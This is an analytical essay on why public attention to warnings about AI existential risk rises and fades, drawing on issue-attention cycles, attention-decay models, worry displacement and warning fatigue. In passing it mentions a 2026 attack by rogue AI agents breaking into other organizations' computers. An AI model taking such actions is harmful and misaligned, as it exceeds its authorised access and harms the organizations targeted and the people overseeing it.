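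The peaks are weaker evidence than they seem. One of the five decades has to come first. An even spread would put 20 percent of the changes in each decade, and natural resources peaked at only 29 percent. Some peaks also have obvious causes other than boredom, such as the Second World War for defense.

Peters and Hogwood also reported that activity was on average 66 percent higher after a peak than before it, which would support Downs's claim that old problems keep some of the attention they gained. But the decades in their data differ in length, since the 1930s begin in March 1933 and the 1970s run until mid-1982. Dividing their counts by the actual number of years in each gives a less consistent result for the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

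| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity was higher after the peak in three areas and lower in two. The figures are counts of government offices, which can outlast public interest by decades.

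Polls on the environment, Downs's own example, are more direct evidence. The magazine Resources describes Harris polls in which Americans named the two or three biggest problems they wanted the president or Congress to deal with. Mentions of pollution and ecology dropped sharply after 1970. Yet answers to direct questions about the environment showed that it had joined education and health as a lasting concern. Resources also reports that the environment still ranked low in January 1996, coming fourteenth when a pollster asked people to pick the most important of fifteen national problems.

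The opinion researcher Robert Cameron Mitchell explained such results by separating salience from strength of opinion. *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (National Academies, 1996) defines his term salience as how much immediate personal interest people take in an issue, and strength as how far they regard it as a national concern and want it solved. Downs's cycle describes salience quite well, but it does not show that people stop believing a problem is serious.

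### Limited space and the demand for novelty

Downs attributed much of the decline to the public's own reactions. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) put more weight on the places where people encounter problems, such as newspapers and legislatures. Each has a limited "carrying capacity." A front page fits only a few stories and a committee can hold only so many hearings, so problems compete for room, and the people promoting a problem have to keep supplying drama.

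Old material is at a disadvantage in the competition for public attention. According to *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, advocates must keep finding new ways to use current events without saturating the public with redundant messages. A few problems reach what Geels and Penna, in a passage reproduced in *Celebrity status*, call "celebrity status." Professionals and activists maintain some public attention for a larger number, and most stay on the margins.

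An editor who put "Experts fear AI could end humanity" on the front page in May 2023 had little reason to print it again in June. If the same experts repeated their warning, it would reach fewer people even if readers were still interested. Because the problem would be that the warning was no longer new, rather than that the public was bored, a new signer, finding or incident could get the same message back into the news.

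The clearest sign of competition for attention comes from social media. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the most popular hashtags in about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the worldwide top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics rose and fell faster, though their peak popularity did not increase. The researchers found a similar speed-up in books, film ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments.

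They explained it with a model adapted from ecology, in which topics compete for attention as species compete for food. In simplified form,

growth of a topic = r × L × (1 − boredom − competition)

where L is the amount of content about the topic and r is the rate at which people produce more by imitating each other. Boredom increases with the amount of recent content on the same topic, and competition increases with the amount of content on other topics. When the two add up to more than 1, the topic shrinks. Older content gradually stops adding to boredom, so a topic can become popular again after a break. A warning repeated after a week should therefore do worse than one repeated after a year.

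The model fits the Twitter data well, but that doesn't prove that boredom and competition are the causes. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also found almost no speed-up in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations, and suggested that popularity matters less in these knowledge-based systems. People who look up existential risk after a warning may behave more like Wikipedia readers than hashtag users.

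Competition between problems also can't fully explain which warnings succeed. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a warning about pesticides, got substantial coverage in the trade journal *Chemical Week*, while *The Limits to Growth*, another major environmental book, got little. Nisbet (2006) used twenty-five years of news coverage to develop a more detailed model, in which waves of coverage depend on where the policy debate takes place, how advocates lobby the media, whether journalists can tell a story about the issue, and what else competes for attention.

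### The finite pool of worry

A rival issue might displace concern as well as coverage. Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can worry only so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one. Earlier studies found that concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. If the idea is right, repeating a warning about AI during a war or a recession would achieve little.

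Covid-19 severely tested the idea that new worries displace old ones. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, their rating fell by 0.10 on a 5-point scale. They also became slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and caused by humans.

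People talked about climate change much less after March 2020. The share of tweets with a British location that contained "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before to 0.064 percent in the six months after. More tweeting on other subjects could explain part of the fall, but total tweeting would have had to more than double to explain all of it.

| Which is the bigger threat to the future? (June 2020) | Covid-19 | Climate change |
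|---|---|---|
| In the United Kingdom | 43% | 42% |
| In Europe | 40% | 45% |
| In the world | 33% | 55% |

The pandemic seems to have drawn attention away from climate change without changing beliefs about it much. However, a third of the people in the 2019 survey did not take part in 2020, and they may have cared less about the climate than those who did. The survey also asked mainly about beliefs, and someone can believe a problem is serious without worrying about it from day to day. School strikes and wildfires between the two surveys may have raised concern and hidden some of the pandemic's effect, though Evensen and colleagues found no link between having heard of such events and a change in views.

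Other evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites some studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic, and others in which it fell during armed conflicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the finite pool of worry with the possibility that worry about one danger may spread to others. If it does spread, fear for jobs should have made Americans more afraid of losing control of AI. The Reuters/Ipsos polls show little sign of this. The share of voters who thought AI could endanger humankind hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, while hostility to AI grew.

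Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which would explain why concern about it held up better during the pandemic than during the recession. People have had much less time to get used to the idea of existential risk from AI, so their concern about it may be easier to displace.

### How quickly people forget

Attention to almost anything falls quickly at first and then slowly. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (Candia and Uzzi, 2020) describes a model of this pattern that Candia had developed earlier with colleagues. In the model, people first hear of something because others are talking about it (communicative memory). Some of it also enters cultural memory, which depends on records such as books, articles and memorials. After the attacks of September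 11, 2001, for example, New Yorkers first talked with close friends about what had happened, and later had newspaper articles, books and commemorations to remind them.

Total attention at time t is the sum of two parts:

- from conversation: u(t) = N × e^(−(p + r)t)
- from records: v(t) = N × r ÷ (p + r − q) × (e^(−qt) − e^(−(p + r)t))

N is the initial attention, and e is the constant, about 2.718. Things drop out of conversation and are forgotten at rate p, they pass from conversation into records at rate r, and people stop consulting the records at rate q. Because p is usually much larger than q, total attention drops steeply and then levels off.

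Suppose an open letter about AI starts with 100 units of attention, and p is 0.5, r is 0.05 and q is 0.01 per week. These values are all invented.

| Weeks after the letter | From conversation | From records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.7 | 3.8 | 61.5 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 52 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The letter loses four-fifths of its audience in the first four weeks and more than half of the rest by week 10, but over the next 42 weeks total attention falls only from 8.7 to 5.5 units. If an equally successful letter came out every year, some attention to each would remain when the next appeared. The total would be 5.5 units just before the second letter, 8.8 just before the third, and never more than about 14 just before any later one. Repetition would therefore raise attention between warnings only modestly, and even this estimate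 is optimistic because it assumes that people find the tenth letter as interesting as the first.

#### Days and years

Attention to real events fades faster than attention to the invented letter. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, tracked English Wikipedia page views for 300 days after earthquakes, plane crashes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of notable people. Interest had a fast part, which shrank by about a third each day, and a slow part, which took over after 10 or 11 days in every category. The slow part typically fell by half between about day 10 and day 100.

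Igarashi and colleagues' formula differs slightly from Candia's because the slow part follows a power of time, t^(−α), rather than an exponential. The general shape is more certain than the formula, since the older models fit almost as well, and one of them fit slightly better for two of the five categories. The study also left out events whose page views never reached 1,000 a day, so its results describe only events that got a lot of attention.

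News coverage also fades quickly. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) found that the burst of mentions after a public figure's death fell below the person's steady baseline after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. If attention to an AI warning faded this fast, a poll taken a month later would miss nearly all of the initial surge.

These curves can't show why attention fell, because boredom, competition and forgetting could all produce them. They do show that a decline within two weeks is normal and needn't mean people have rejected a warning. Attention can even fall while a danger is growing. Studies cited in *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo* found that attention to Covid-19 on Twitter peaked in late January 2020 and then collapsed, before most of the world had gone into lockdown.

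It is less clear whether forgetting is speeding up. Candia and Uzzi found that inventors and physicists forgot patents and papers faster as the number of patents and papers grew, whereas Lorenz-Spreen's team found almost no speed-up in citations within the same collection of physics journals. However, Candia and Uzzi measured how citations declined as papers aged, while Lorenz-Spreen's team measured how sharply citations to the most popular papers rose and fell.

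### Warning fatigue

People may also stop listening because earlier warnings seemed to be wrong. Tornado warnings are a good way to study this effect because forecasters issue many of them and soon know which were false alarms. An analysis of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more.

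The obvious interpretation is that people who have taken shelter for nothing are slower to do so the next time. But forecasters may issue more false alarms in places where tornadoes are also harder to detect or houses are weaker, and statistical controls may not remove all such differences. Later research had mixed results. In one survey, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how many false alarms residents thought they had experienced, though it did predict how they responded to warnings. This is puzzling if fatigue comes from people consciously counting false alarms.

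A tornado warning applies to a particular place for a limited time, so residents can check it the same evening. "AI could cause human extinction" has no deadline, and another quiet year doesn't prove it false. Suppose Denise thinks two views equally likely, one that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction each year and the other that it has none. After three years in which nobody goes extinct, she should still give the alarming view a probability of

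0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 1) = 42 percent

If the alarming view had been that extinction was 90 percent likely within a year, a single quiet year should have reduced confidence in that view from 50 percent to 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 percent.

One respondent told Rethink Priorities that everyone was still here 39 years after his paper on AI destroying humanity, treating the old prediction as a false alarm. Repeated warnings without dates may therefore lose credibility slowly, and perhaps more than they should. Precautions make this worse, because when a warning persuades people to prevent a disaster, it can look as if the warning was wrong.

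Some of the warnings of September 2026 included timeframes. Amodei described what could happen within 6–12 months, and Hinton gave legislators about a year to act, so a quiet 2027 would not strictly prove either man wrong. But many people would probably remember both remarks as failed predictions. Giving a date makes a warning more urgent, but if the date passes quietly, people will probably take the next warning less seriously.

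### Climate change and nuclear war

People have warned about two older dangers for long enough that these explanations can be compared. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. The state of the economy and signals from politicians had the largest effects on concern. News coverage also affected it, but the coverage itself depended largely on the economy and on what politicians did. Efforts to inform the public about the science had very little effect, and extreme weather had none.

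The effect of the economy supports the finite pool of worry hypothesis, at least for that decade. The weak effect of scientific information suggests that scientists may not hold the public's attention by repeating their warnings. The importance of politicians is harder to explain, because none of the explanations so far gives party leaders much of a role. It suggests that what Trump, Sanders and Bannon say about AI could affect public concern more than another letter from researchers would.

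However, nine years of quarterly data contain only 36 points, and several possible causes changed at the same time. The recession arrived as the parties were diverging on climate policy, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The finding about weather also seems to conflict with an earlier episode. Scientists' claims about global warming got little public attention until the extreme heat and drought of summer 1988. Perhaps a dramatic event matters most when a problem is new to the public. By 2002 most Americans had heard of global warming, and another heat wave gave them little reason to change their minds.

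#### Nuclear weapons after 1963

In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer described how American activism against nuclear weapons declined after 1963, although the weapons remained. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty made the danger seem smaller and ended the atmospheric tests that had spread radioactive fallout. The Vietnam War soon gave activists something more immediate to oppose.

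People seem to have lost interest after a partial success for which most of them gave up nothing, whereas Downs would have expected them to lose interest as they realized what they would have to give up for a solution. Limited attention explains the effect of Vietnam better, though it is hard to tell whether the war made people less worried about nuclear war or only took up their time and space in their newspapers. Fatigue may also have contributed, since people had been hearing warnings of nuclear war since 1945 and no such war had happened.

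Public concern about nuclear weapons had persisted, and it revived in the early 1980s as US-Soviet relations worsened and both sides deployed new missiles in Europe. A campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals drew huge crowds of protesters, who already had some idea of what a nuclear weapon could do.

A similar loss of interest could follow a modest success on AI. Suppose governments and companies stopped AI agents from breaking into other organizations' computers. This would be an improvement, but it would also remove the incidents that journalists write about, even if nobody yet knew how to control a much more capable system.

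### One cycle or several waves

At first glance, public attention to AI risk looks like the beginning of Downs's cycle. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, and by the end of 2024 fewer Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race.

But the reasons Downs gave for a decline are hard to find here. No government had imposed an expensive solution that could have put people off, and support for slowing AI development remained high. There is also little evidence of the euphoria that Downs expected before the decline. The signers of the extinction statement asked for AI risk to become a global priority without offering a plan that the public could be enthusiastic about.

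Attention then came back. Searches for AI and suicide surged in 2025 after the death of Adam Raine, and in September 2026 most Americans said they had followed news of the calls for a slowdown. Downs allowed for "spasmodic recurrences," so this doesn't refute his account. But a weakness of the account is that it fits almost any series of rises and falls, since its stages can be any length and the last one permits revivals.

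Public attention to AI risk may be better described as a series of waves, each set off by a new event. The waves were about extinction in 2023, chatbots and children in 2025, and rogue agents and the speed of AI research in 2026. This is close to what Hilgartner and Bosk predicted when they wrote that competition for limited space produces "successive waves of problem definitions." On this view, the quiet periods came because there was less news, not because people had made up their minds about AI.

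The extinction statement came only two months after the pause letter and had much the same theme, yet Trippenbach's team judged that it attracted more attention than any similar effort. This suggests that repetition alone does not make people lose interest. This time, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a blunt sentence about extinction, and that kind of novelty may be enough to start a wave of attention without a disaster.

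Warning fatigue is the explanation that fits the record worst so far. The warnings of September 2026 seem to have reached an unusually large audience, even though the public had been hearing warnings for more than three years. But they followed a real attack by AI agents, so they don't show how many people a similar warning would reach in a year without such an attack.

One weakness in the case for waves is that AI produces so much news that anyone looking back can find an event near every peak and forget similar events that had no effect. A fair test would require listing the important incidents and warnings in advance, using fixed criteria, and then checking whether attention rose more after them than at other times. The record is also short, with a handful of peaks over three years, compared with decades of data for climate change or nuclear weapons.

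Waves of attention alone don't explain why unprompted awareness of AI as a cause of extinction kept growing, from 12 percent in April 2023 to 34 percent in August 2026. The two-rate model may explain it, because each wave can leave some slowly fading attention for the next to build on. But the Existential Risk Observatory measured awareness only five times, and never during the twenty months before December 2025, so it could have missed rises and falls in between. Measuring awareness after several months without a major incident would be more informative. If it stayed near a third, the waves would have had a lasting effect, but if it fell back toward the 15 percent of April 2024, much of the increase would have depended on the news.
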